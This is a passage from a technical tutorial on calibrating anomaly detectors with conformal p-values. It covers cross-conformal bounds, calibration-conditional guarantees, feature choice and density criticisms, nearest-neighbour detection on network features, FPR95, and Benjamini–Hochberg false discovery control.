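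Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, define several such methods. Leave-one-out trains n functions, each missing one point. The bootstrap version trains on samples drawn with replacement and scores each point using the functions whose samples left it out. Each method has a basic form, which trains one more function on all the data to score the test input, and a "plus" form, which keeps all the earlier functions. Writing s₋ᵢ for a function trained without xᵢ, the plus form computes

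p(η) = (1 + #{ i : s₋ᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ s₋ᵢ(η) }) / (n + 1),

so that it always compares two scores from the same function.

The scores come from overlapping training sets, so the proof for the split procedure does not apply. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore call these p-values heuristic approximations without a finite-sample proof. There is no such proof for the exact level α, but a simple argument shows that the plus form of leave-one-out keeps the false-alarm rate below 2α. Barber and colleagues used the same kind of argument for regression in 2019.

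Suppose η is nominal, and every two of the n + 1 points (the n nominal points and η) are compared using the function trained on the other n − 1. A point's p-value is 1 plus the number of comparisons in which it scores at least as high as the other point, all divided by n + 1. If m of the points have p-values of at most α, each of them scores at least as high as the other point in at most α(n + 1) − 1 comparisons. There are m(m − 1)/2 comparisons between two of these m points, and in each, at least one point scores at least as high as the other. That makes an average of at least (m − 1)/2 such comparisons per point, so m is at most 2α(n + 1) − 1. Since η is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 points, its chance of being among the m is less than 2α. The argument requires a training method whose result doesn't depend on the order of its data.

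The basic forms have no such bound, because a function trained on more data can give systematically different scores. K-LPE with the added 1s is the basic leave-one-out method, and its mismatch errs towards too few alarms. RankAD can raise too many. When every preference pair falls short of the margin, as in the nine-point example, its scores grow with the square of the number of training points. In that case, with ten folds, the function trained on all the data gives scores about 23% larger in magnitude than those used for calibration. The least typical points have negative scores, so new nominal inputs of that kind look more unusual than they should, and false alarms increase.

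| Method | Functions to train | Points used for calibration | Proven bound on the average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | Held-out points | α |
| Full | 1 per test input, or a quick update for neighbour distances | All | α |
| Leave-one-out, plus form | 1 per nominal point | All | 2α |
| Ten-fold, plus form | 10 | All | Weaker than α; close to it in practice if the scorer is stable |
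| Ten-fold, basic form | 11 | All | None without assuming a stable scorer |

Operators usually have plenty of nominal data, so the split procedure is their best default. The other methods are worth their extra computation when only a few hundred points are available.

### The rate of the detector actually built

The guarantee that the false-alarm rate is at most α is marginal, meaning it averages over the random draw of the calibration set. But an operator draws one calibration set and uses it for every input. If that set contains too few unusual points, the cutoff will be too high, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as it is in use.

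For the split procedure, the distribution of this error is known exactly. The detector's false-alarm rate is the probability that a new nominal input scores below the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores. If there are no ties, the probability of scoring below a randomly drawn nominal score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The detector's rate is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) build on this result to get stronger guarantees in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

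With 999 calibration points and α = 0.01, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, which has mean 0.010. 90% of detectors built this way have a rate between about 0.005 and 0.016. The table gives the same calculation for other calibration sizes.

| Calibration points | Range that holds 90% of detectors at α = 0.01 | Chance that the rate exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.05% to 2.98% | 22% |
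| 499 | 0.40% to 1.82% | 13% |
| 999 | 0.54% to 1.57% | 7% |
| 1,999 | 0.66% to 1.39% | 2% |
| 4,999 | 0.78% to 1.24% | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 0.84% to 1.17% | Below 0.01% |

Bates and colleagues point out that the relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα). It therefore depends on nα, the expected number of calibration points below the cutoff. A relative spread of around 10% requires about 100 such points, which means 10,000 calibration points at level 0.01 and 100,000 at level 0.001.

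This is mainly a problem at low target false-alarm rates. The operator in the opening section could handle 100 false alerts a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000. With 999 calibration points, the cutoff for that rate is the lowest calibration score. 90% of detectors calibrated this way would average between 5 and 299 false alerts a day.

A growing reference set avoids relying on a single fixed sample. Laxhammar and Falkman describe an algorithm that adds each new example to the set after testing it. The false-alarm rate should then approach the chosen level over time if the normal examples are independent draws from one distribution. This requires knowing which examples are normal. Adding only those that passed the test would leave out the most unusual normal examples and increase false alarms. Laxhammar and Falkman suggest having a person check the flagged examples and adding everything except confirmed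 anomalies, although missed anomalies would still enter the set.

### Guarantees for one calibration set

An operator with a fixed calibration set can instead lower the cutoff until the false-alarm rate is very likely to be at most α. This calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the detector actually built, unless the calibration set was misleading, which has a small probability δ.

For a single level α chosen in advance, the operator can set the cutoff by picking the largest k for which a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) variable is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 1,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, k is 6, so the cutoff moves from the 10th-lowest calibration score to the 6th-lowest, and the average false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.6%. This guarantee also needs more data. At level 0.01, it requires at least 230 calibration points for 90% confidence and 299 for 95%, and at those minimum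 sizes the cutoff is the lowest score.

Operators who choose the level after looking at the results, or who use a procedure that chooses the cutoff from the data, need a guarantee that covers all levels at once. Bates and colleagues provide one by enlarging the p-values. They choose numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most bᵢ for every i. They then replace a conformal p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ and leave a p-value of 1 unchanged.

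An input with p-value i/(n + 1) scores below the i-th lowest calibration score. The true share of nominal inputs that score that low is therefore at most the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which is at most bᵢ. The new p-value is then at least as large as the true one for every input at once, so a detector that flags low values can't exceed its chosen false-alarm rate.

Many sequences satisfy the condition, and the best ones stay small where i is small, since only low p-values trigger alarms. Bates and colleagues compare four:

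- The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds the same amount to every p-value. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, their formula raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.04. (Their text says more than 0.1, which does not match the formula.)
- The Simes adjustment, based on an inequality for ordered p-values, raises it only to 0.0046. A p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377.
- The asymptotic adjustment raises the smallest to about 0.0041 and is tighter for moderately small p-values, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large n.
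- The Monte Carlo adjustment takes the smaller of the Simes and asymptotic values and uses simulation to restore the guarantee for finite n.

The simulation takes little computation because it needs only uniform random numbers. Bates and colleagues report that the calculation takes a few seconds for n up to 10,000. Uniform numbers are enough because the ranks of nominal scores have the same distribution whatever the data and the scorer. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) also uses this fact to bound errors over a batch of inputs.

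Covering all levels at once requires a lower cutoff than covering one. With n = 1,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the Simes adjustment moves the cutoff to the 4th-lowest calibration score, for an average false-alarm rate of 0.4%. However large the calibration set, a Simes-adjusted test at level α behaves at best like an ordinary test at level 0.75α. The Monte Carlo adjustment does not have this limit, so it is the better choice for large calibration sets. An operator who has settled on one level needs neither adjustment and can use the Beta cutoff.

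### What the stronger guarantee costs in missed anomalies

Bates and colleagues measured the loss of power on seven public data sets. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, calibrated it on at most 2,000 points and repeated this on many random splits. Anomalies made up 10% of the test sets. The experiments used the procedure explained in Step 6 to control the false discovery rate (the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are nominal) at a target of 0.2, rather than controlling the false-alarm rate. The conditional p-values used the Monte Carlo adjustment with δ = 0.1.

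The table shows five of the data sets. The first two numeric columns give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across splits, which should be at most 0.2 for nine in ten operators to meet the target.

| Data set | 90th percentile, marginal | 90th percentile, conditional | Mean power, marginal | Mean power, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 0.754 | 0.684 |
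| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Mammography | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |

With marginal p-values, the average over splits was close to or below the target on every data set, as the theory predicts, but the unluckier operators exceeded it. The conditional p-values fixed this, apart from a negligible excess on the credit card data. The price varied enormously. On Shuttle, where the anomalies score far below nearly all nominal points, it was close to zero. On Digits, the detector lost more than three quarters of its detections. The split left only about 1,100 calibration points there, and many anomalies had p-values that were small but not small enough to survive the adjustment. (On the two data sets not shown, the isolation forest found almost no anomalies with either method.)

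In a simulation with 1,000 calibration points, marginal p-values again failed to protect 90% of operators. Only a very large calibration set solved the problem. Collecting more nominal data is therefore often the better remedy, because it narrows the spread without reducing power.

### Software for calibration

Operators can use existing software for all of this. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, a package that adds conformal p-values to detectors from the Python libraries scikit-learn and PyOD or to the operator's own scoring function. The package offers split, cross-validated, leave-one-out and bootstrap calibration, as well as the conditional adjustments of Bates and colleagues. It can also calibrate a detector that is already trained, given a held-out set of nominal points, but only with the split method. If the nominal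 data have shifted, it can weight the calibration points, which Step 7 covers.

In their demonstration, Hennhöfer and colleagues calibrated an isolation forest on 1,000 points of the Shuttle data. At a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the observed rate was 0.18 and the power was 0.99. This agrees with the Shuttle row above, but it is a single run on the easiest of those data sets, so it shows that the software works, not how well it would detect anomalies on other data.

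The `alpha` in the package's main selection function is the target for the false discovery rate, not the false-alarm level. An operator who wants to flag 1% of nominal inputs can instead request the p-values and flag every input whose p-value is at most 0.01. Internally, the package uses higher scores for more anomalous inputs, the opposite of this report's convention, so a RankAD score needs its sign reversed or its direction declared. The `Probabilistic` option replaces ranks with a smooth density estimate and can produce arbitrarily small p-values, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

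Hennhöfer and colleagues also warn that some PyOD detectors, including COPOD, ECOD and LOCI, are incompatible with conformal calibration because they do not score new inputs with a fixed function after training. Their p-values would look ordinary, but the guarantee on the false-alarm rate would not apply.

### A checklist for a claimed false-alarm rate

When a developer or vendor states that a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, these questions help to judge the claim:

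- **Which data set the threshold?** The calibration points must have played no part in training, feature selection, scaling or tuning, unless the method treats them and the test input alike, as full calibration does.
- **How many calibration points were there?** At level 0.01, fewer than 99 can't support an ordinary conformal threshold, and 999 leave the rate uncertain by about half its value in either direction.
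- **Does the p-value include the added 1s, and do low values go to unusual inputs?** Step 2 gives a quick test for a reversed sign.
- **Is the rate an average over possible calibration sets or a bound for this detector?** A bound should come with its confidence, such as 90%.
- **Did anyone choose the level, the split or the scorer after seeing the calibration results?** Picking the most favourable of several splits invalidates the guarantee. A conditional guarantee for all levels permits a late choice of level but not of split.
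- **Is the rate a share of nominal inputs or a share of alerts?** Only the first is a false-alarm rate.
- **Did anyone count alarms on further nominal data?** If so, the claim should include the number of inputs and an interval, as in Step 3.
- **Do the calibration points resemble nominal inputs in service?** Data from a few users or an earlier period may not be exchangeable with today's inputs, and then none of the proofs in this step apply.

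## Step 5: Choose the features and measure what is missed

Calibration gives the right false-alarm rate for any score, including a worthless one. At level 0.01, a detector that scores inputs at random, like the one in the opening section, flags 1% of nominal inputs and 1% of anomalies. With 10,000 nominal inputs and 100 anomalies, it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch about one anomaly. Counting alarms on fresh nominal data, as in Step 3, would not reveal this problem.

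Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, got a similar result with photographs of dogs. They trained image classifiers on ten breeds and used five other breeds as anomalies. For each new image, they computed a conformal p-value against each of the ten breeds and kept the largest. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the chosen limit, because the largest p-value can't be lower than the one for the image's own breed. But in two of three versions the AUC was exactly 50%, no better than a random score. In the third it was 2.4%, so the anomalies were nearly always ranked as more normal than the nominal images. With its usual score and no p-values, the method had an AUC of 99.55% on the same data.

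Karzanov and Detyniecki suspect that their calibration sets were too small. By their figures, each breed had only about 14 calibration images, so no p-value could be lower than 1/15, or 0.067, and a detector at level 0.05 could never flag anything. Coarse p-values also create ties, which pull the AUC towards 50%. But coarse p-values can't reverse the order of the images, so something else must explain the AUC of 2.4%.

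### The features decide what counts as unusual

Even with plenty of calibration data, power depends on how the operator describes the inputs. Suppose the operator monitors the time between requests to a server, and normal gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 second. The density at a gap of x seconds is e^(−x), which is highest at zero. The density rule at level 0.05 therefore flags the longest 5% of gaps, those above 3.0 seconds.

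If the operator records the logarithm of the gap instead, the density becomes x · e^(−x). This is highest at 1 second and low at both ends, so the rule now flags very short gaps as well as very long ones.

| Gap | Density, in seconds | p-value | Density, in logarithms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.011 |
| 1 second | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 4 seconds | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.095 |

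At level 0.05, the detector that uses seconds flags the 4-second gap and passes the 0.01-second gap. The detector that uses logarithms does the opposite. Both have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Which one is better depends on whether the operator worries about stalled connections or bursts of automated requests, and the nominal data don't show which.

In general, an invertible transformation T divides the density at x by |T′(x)|, the factor by which it stretches the space around x. (In several dimensions, the factor is the Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume.) Neighbour distances change too, because stretching a region moves the points in it further apart.

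### Can a perfect density model still fail?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this dependence to argue against density-based detection in general. An invertible transformation loses no information, so they argue that it should not change which inputs count as anomalies, at least for a method with unlimited data. Density-based methods fail this requirement however well they estimate the density.

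They also prove that the order of the points can change in almost any way. Take any continuous score s that stays above some positive constant. In one dimension, the transformation

T(x) = ∫ f₀(t)/s(t) dt, integrated up to x,

stretches the space around x by f₀(x)/s(x), so the density after the transformation is exactly s(x). With a constant s, every point has the same density and the density rule can't order them at all. Requiring the transformed data to have the same distribution as the original doesn't remove the problem. In two or more dimensions, some transformation preserves the whole nominal distribution and still swaps the densities of any two chosen points.

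Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the objection with an image of 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about 1 in 1,000 are white, and about 1 in 10,000 are a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the black pixels spread over a range of colours 1,000 times larger than the white ones, so the two have the same density, and the density rule flags only the dark grey. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

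Those who have replied to this argument accept its mathematics. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that density is the best possible score in any space where anomalies are uniformly distributed. They conjecture that some transformation always makes the anomalies uniform. This is plausible, since Le Lan and Dinh describe a construction that makes almost any known density uniform, but using it on the anomalies requires knowing their distribution. An operator who knew that could use the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ from the opening section without the transformation. Stretching the space divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, and they acknowledge that a ratio needs an explicit guess about the anomalies.

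Other replies address the failure that prompted the debate, which is that density models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, often give higher density to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For one such model, the AUC was 6.4%. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain that a region can have very high density and still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) find that density separates the two sets well when computed from a classifier's internal values instead of pixels. They conclude that density is not inherently flawed as a score. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument, because Ding and colleagues changed the features.

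The failure also seems to be rarer outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a density model on 47 tabular data sets and found an average AUC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the difference to tabular data having fewer and less correlated features. However, they count a low AUC as a failure of density only if most competing detectors do clearly better. On the yeast data set, the density model and most competitors had AUCs below 0.5, so the case doesn't count as a failure, even though an operator would still miss the anomalies.

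### Distances lose contrast in many dimensions

Adding features to cover more kinds of anomaly is risky because irrelevant features hide the relevant ones. If d independent features are each standard normal on nominal data, the distance between two nominal points is about √(2d), with a standard deviation close to 1 however large d is. With 4,096 features, nominal points are about 90 apart, give or take 1. For a typical point with 1,000 others around it, the furthest is then only about 6% further away than the nearest, whereas in two dimensions it is roughly 80 times as far away.

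An anomaly that differs in only one feature has little effect on such distances when there are many features. Suppose a detector ranks inputs by their average squared distance to the nominal data. An anomaly with one feature 5 standard deviations higher than usual adds 25 to this distance. With 10 features, the distance has a standard deviation of 4.5 across nominal points, and a detector at level 0.01 catches about 87% of these anomalies. With 4,096 features, the standard deviation is 91 and the detector catches about 2%. A detector that used only the affected feature would catch 99%.

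Inputs that are too average cause a different problem. A point with all 4,096 features at their means is about 64 from almost every nominal point. Nominal points are farther than that from one another, so neighbour distance ranks the point as highly typical, even though no nominal point has all its features so close to their means. A blank image or an empty text could plausibly produce such a point.

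Typicality tests, which Le Lan and Dinh discuss, address this by flagging inputs whose log-density is unusually high or low. To apply the same idea to neighbour distances, the operator finds the median distance among the training points, uses −|R(η) − median| as the score, and calibrates it as usual. The resulting test has somewhat less power against ordinary remote anomalies, and it still depends on the choice of features.

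Assuming independent features is pessimistic. Real features are often strongly correlated, so the data vary in far fewer directions than there are features, and neighbour distances keep more of their contrast.

### Nearest neighbours among a network's features

An image or text classifier already turns each input into a few hundred or a few thousand internal values. These often reflect the content of the input better than its raw pixels or characters do, which makes them natural features for a detector. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, brought the K-th-neighbour distance into this setting, where they say researchers had largely overlooked it. Combined with the calibration from Step 4, their method works as follows:

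1. Run the training inputs through the network and record each one's features from the penultimate layer, the last layer before the class scores.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1.
3. Score a new input by minus the distance from its normalised vector to the K-th nearest training vector.
4. Set the cutoff using nominal inputs that played no part in training the network or in the reference set.

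This is the distance from K-LPE, applied to different features. Sun and colleagues found that plain neighbour distances in a standard classifier's features did not work well, and they attribute their improved results to normalisation and compact features. After normalisation, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The detector therefore compares only directions and can't detect an anomaly whose features differ from nominal ones only in length.

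The training method affects how compact the features are. Sun and colleagues compared ordinary classifier training with supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of images from the same class together. They used 512 features and 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with K = 50. Their K roughly agrees with the n^(2/5) rule from Step 1, which gives about 76.

The penultimate layer is a common choice but not always the right one. A classifier can discard information that doesn't help it tell its classes apart, and that information may be what distinguishes an anomaly. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) takes features from the encoder of a network that labels the parts of a scene. It scores each location in the image by the average distance from its features to the nearest reference features, so it can show which part of the image is unusual. Euclidean distance worked best in that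 paper.

Step 4 matters more for features from a network than for measured features. A network fits its training images more closely than new ones, so the features of new nominal inputs can look unusual by comparison. A cutoff based on training features may then raise too many false alarms. Karzanov and Detyniecki keep two calibration sets for a related reason. Their training method uses one repeatedly, so they compute the final p-values from the other. If someone else trained the network, the operator may not know which inputs it was trained on, so recently collected nominal data is the safer choice for calibration.

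### Replacing the search with a cheaper scorer

With 50,000 reference vectors of 512 features, an exact search compares about 26 million coordinates per input. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, so many operators can keep the search. Others can rank the reference vectors by neighbour distance and train a function on the ranking, as RankAD does. For each new input, the function needs only the features that the network already computes.

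Normalised vectors are never more than 2 apart, so no input is extremely remote, but RankAD can still rank an unusual input too high. An input whose feature vector is at right angles to all the training vectors is √2 from each of them, so its kernel values are all equal. Since RankAD's weights sum to zero, the input's score is 0, whatever the kernel width. If the least typical training points have negative scores, this input ranks as more typical than they do. The check from Step 2 is therefore still needed, and the floor on kernel values has to be above exp(−2/σ²) to catch such inputs. The main RankAD experiments used at most 36 features, so they don't show how well RankAD imitates a ranking in 512 dimensions.

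The operator should calibrate the trained function itself, since a cutoff for the neighbour distance does not carry over.

### What "false-positive rate at 95%" measures

Papers on neural networks usually report AUC and FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class the paper calls positive.

Sun and colleagues, like Karzanov and Detyniecki, call nominal inputs positive. They set the cutoff so that 95% of nominal inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies that also pass. In this report's terms, FPR95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the power at that rate is 1 − FPR95.

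If anomalies are the positive class, the cutoff instead catches 95% of the anomalies, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at that cutoff. An operator needs a sample of anomalies to set this cutoff.

Neither version gives the power at a level such as 0.01. The table shows this for a detector that flags high values of a standard normal input, tested on two kinds of normally distributed anomaly.

| | Anomalies with mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Anomalies with mean 1.98, standard deviation 0.5 |
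|---|---|---|
| FPR95, nominal inputs positive | 25% | 25% |
| FPR95, anomalies positive | 61% | 12% |
| Power at α = 0.01 | 63% | 24% |
| Power at α = 0.001 | 48% | 1% |

The detector does equally well on both kinds of unusual input by the version of FPR95 that Sun and colleagues use. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it catches about half of one kind and almost none of the other. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in FPR95, the operator in the opening section, with 100,000 inputs a day, would get 5,000 false alerts a day, ten times as many as the reviewers can check.

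FPR95 also doesn't measure whether a detector keeps to its chosen false-alarm rate once deployed. By definition, it uses a cutoff that passes 95% of nominal inputs, whereas an operator sets the cutoff beforehand and may get a different false-alarm rate from the one chosen.

### How much these detectors catch

At a false-alarm rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, the neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues caught an average of 71% of anomalies from five other image sets with ordinary training and 89% with contrastive training. A rival method that models each class as a Gaussian caught 62% and 83% on the same features. Detection rates varied widely with the type of anomaly. With contrastive training, the neighbour detector caught 98% of house numbers and 77% of photographs of places, but only 61% of images from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has different classes.

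Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, as nominal data. They compared three encoders, which are networks pretrained without class labels. Each produces 768 features, so the number of dimensions does not explain the differences. The table converts their FPR95 values for the K-th-neighbour score into power at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They don't say which class is positive in their definition of FPR95, so the conversion assumes it is the nominal class.

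| Encoder | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 11% | 58% | 2% | 19% | 23% |
| DINO | 35% | 75% | 32% | 25% | 42% |
| DINOv2 | 74% | 65% | 97% | 42% | 70% |

With MAE features, the detector flagged 2% of the iNaturalist photographs, which show plants and animals, while a random score would flag 5%. With DINOv2 features, the same scoring rule flagged 97%. DINOv2 also learned from a larger and different collection of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, the choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of scoring rule. When Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues replaced the neighbour distance with a diffusion model that estimates density, the average power with DINOv2 fell only from 70% to 68%.

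Anomalies that closely resemble nominal data are still hard to detect. Karzanov and Detyniecki tested ten existing methods and their own on photographs of the retina. The nominal images covered five grades of diabetic eye disease, and the anomalies showed other eye conditions. Their method had the lowest miss rate, which was 73% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Results can also depend on which data set is treated as nominal. The density model of Järve and colleagues had an AUC of 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as nominal and CIFAR-100 as anomalous, but 0.73 with the roles reversed.

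The results are weaker on text. Kim and colleagues tested seven neural detectors, none based on neighbour distance, on features that language models computed from several text collections. Their density model did best on a set of news articles, with an AUC of 0.76, but reached only 0.62 on Amazon reviews and 0.50 on IMDB film reviews. No method exceeded 0.54 on the film reviews. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate or power at a chosen level, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many unusual prompts a calibrated detector would catch.

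### Applying the procedure to language-model inputs

The same procedure applies to texts that users send to a language model, but the operator has a few more decisions to make. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a feature vector for each token at every layer. To get one vector per text, the operator can use the last token's vector or average the vectors of all the tokens. Averaging can hide a short unusual passage in a long text, for the same reason that using 4,096 features can hide an unusual one.

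Another option is to score a text by the probability the model assigns to it. Every additional token multiplies this probability by a number no greater than 1, so long texts look improbable even when they are ordinary. Averaging the log-probability per token removes most of this effect. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to densities also has a counterpart for text. They point out that texts with similar meanings can get different probabilities depending on how the model divides them into tokens, and even on the language they are written in.

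A useful test of such a detector would report the number of calibration texts, the false-alarm rate on fresh nominal texts at the chosen level, and the share of each kind of anomaly detected at the same cutoff. Messages from one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the operator should assign each conversation entirely to training, calibration or testing. Taking one message from each conversation also avoids counting near-copies as independent evidence.

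### Estimating power with stand-in anomalies

To estimate power without real anomalies, the operator needs stand-ins, which can be records of past incidents, data from another source, or classes held out of the nominal data, as with the dog breeds. The operator fixes the detector and its cutoff, then counts how many stand-ins it flags. The binomial interval from Step 3 gives the uncertainty. For example, if the detector flags 140 of 200 stand-ins, its power against that kind of anomaly is between about 63% and 76% with 95% confidence.

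Stand-ins can also guide the choice of layer, encoder and K. The false-alarm rate still holds as long as the operator makes these choices before using the calibration set. But if the operator uses the same stand-ins to estimate power, the estimate will be too optimistic. Keeping whole kinds of anomaly for the final test is better than splitting each kind in half, because the test then measures how well the detector works on kinds it wasn't tuned for.

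An operator with enough past anomalies can train the scorer on them. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes conformal p-values for scorers that learn from nominal data alone, from nominal data and labelled anomalies, or from nominal data and an unlabelled pool that includes the test inputs. The p-values can be valid in all three cases, provided that the scorer treats the calibration points and nominal test inputs alike. A scorer trained on labelled anomalies should catch more anomalies of the same kind, but it may do worse on new kinds.

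Measuring power on synthetic anomalies needs particular care. Karzanov and Detyniecki create theirs by moving away from the centre of a class, in directions where nominal data vary little, until the point is more unusual than 95% of calibration points but less unusual than the top 1%. They use these points to train the classifier, which is reasonable. But a detector using the same score would flag all of them at level 0.05 and none at level 0.01 because of how they were made, so testing its power on them would be circular.

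Stand-ins can't show how the detector will do on kinds of anomaly that nobody thought to include. If a tenth of future anomalies are of a kind that the detector never catches, its overall power can't exceed 90%, even if it flags every stand-in. The lowest power across the kinds of stand-in is more informative than the average, which depends on how many easy kinds the operator included. People who disguise harmful inputs as normal ones can also defeat a detector that does well on every stand-in.

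Once the detector is in service, reviewers can measure real misses by checking a random sample of the inputs it passed. If they check 1,000 and find no anomalies, up to 0.37% of the passed inputs could still be anomalies, with 95% confidence. For a service with 100,000 inputs a day, that could mean up to about 370 misses a day. To rule out more than 37 a day, reviewers would need to check about 10,000 passed inputs and find no anomalies.

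## Step 6: Control errors over many inputs

Suppose that 100 of the day's 100,000 inputs are anomalies. A detector with a level of 0.01 and a power of 0.8 flags 999 of the 99,900 nominal inputs and 80 of the anomalies. The false-alarm rate is the 1% the operator chose, but only 7% of the 1,079 alerts are anomalies.

At level 0.001, with the same power, there would be about 100 false alerts and 44% of alerts would be right. For 90% of alerts to be right, the level would have to be about 1 in 11,000. The level needed depends on how many anomalies arrive, which the operator doesn't know in advance, so the operator has to use the data to choose it.

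### The false discovery rate

The false discovery proportion is the share of flagged inputs that are nominal, or 0 if the detector flags nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value. We write q for the FDR the operator is willing to accept, such as 0.1.

The false-alarm rate divides false alerts by the number of nominal inputs, while the FDR divides them by the number of alerts. More anomalies therefore lower the FDR of a fixed cutoff but leave its false-alarm rate unchanged. On a day without anomalies, every alert is false, so any alert makes the false discovery proportion 1 and the FDR equals the probability of raising at least one alert. A procedure that controls the FDR at q = 0.1 raises no alerts on at least 90% of such days, whereas a detector at level 0.01 raises about 1,000 alerts on each.

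### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the FDR in 1995. It takes the p-values of a batch of m inputs and works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with qk/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than qk/m.
4. Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

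The table shows this for ten inputs with q = 0.1. The p-values come from 499 calibration points, so they are multiples of 0.002.

| k | p-value | qk/m | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.520 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | No |
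| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | No |

The largest qualifying k is 5, so the procedure flags five inputs, including the third, which failed its own comparison. Stopping at the first failure is a common mistake and would flag only two inputs.

The rule works by estimating the share of flags that are false at each cutoff t. At most about mt nominal inputs should have p-values of t or less, so if the cutoff flags R inputs, the false share is roughly mt/R or less. The procedure picks the largest cutoff for which this estimate is at most q. In the example, the cutoff is 0.046 and the estimate is 10 × 0.046/5 = 0.092.

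The estimate treats all m inputs as nominal. If only a fraction π₀ of them are, the FDR is at most π₀q, which is stricter than the q the operator asked for. Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the large p-values, which come mostly from nominal inputs, and runs the procedure at q divided by the estimated π₀. This helps when a tenth or more of the inputs are anomalies. In the alert queue, π₀ is 0.999, so the correction changes almost nothing.

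### Why a shared calibration set does not break it

The original proof assumes that the p-values of nominal inputs are independent, but conformal p-values are not, because the detector ranks every input against the same calibration scores. If the calibration set happens to contain few unusual points, every input in the batch gets a lower p-value than it should.

Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two nominal p-values is only 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 with 999 calibration points. These small correlations add up over the many pairs in a batch. When a statistic sums a function of the p-values, the dependence multiplies its variance by about 1 + m/n.

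This is enough to invalidate Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any anomalies by adding up the logarithms of its p-values. With three times as many test inputs as calibration points, a test at level 0.05 raises a false alarm for 20.5% of batches with no anomalies. For one in ten calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or higher. With 100,000 inputs and 10,000 calibration points, the formula gives an average false-alarm rate of 31%.

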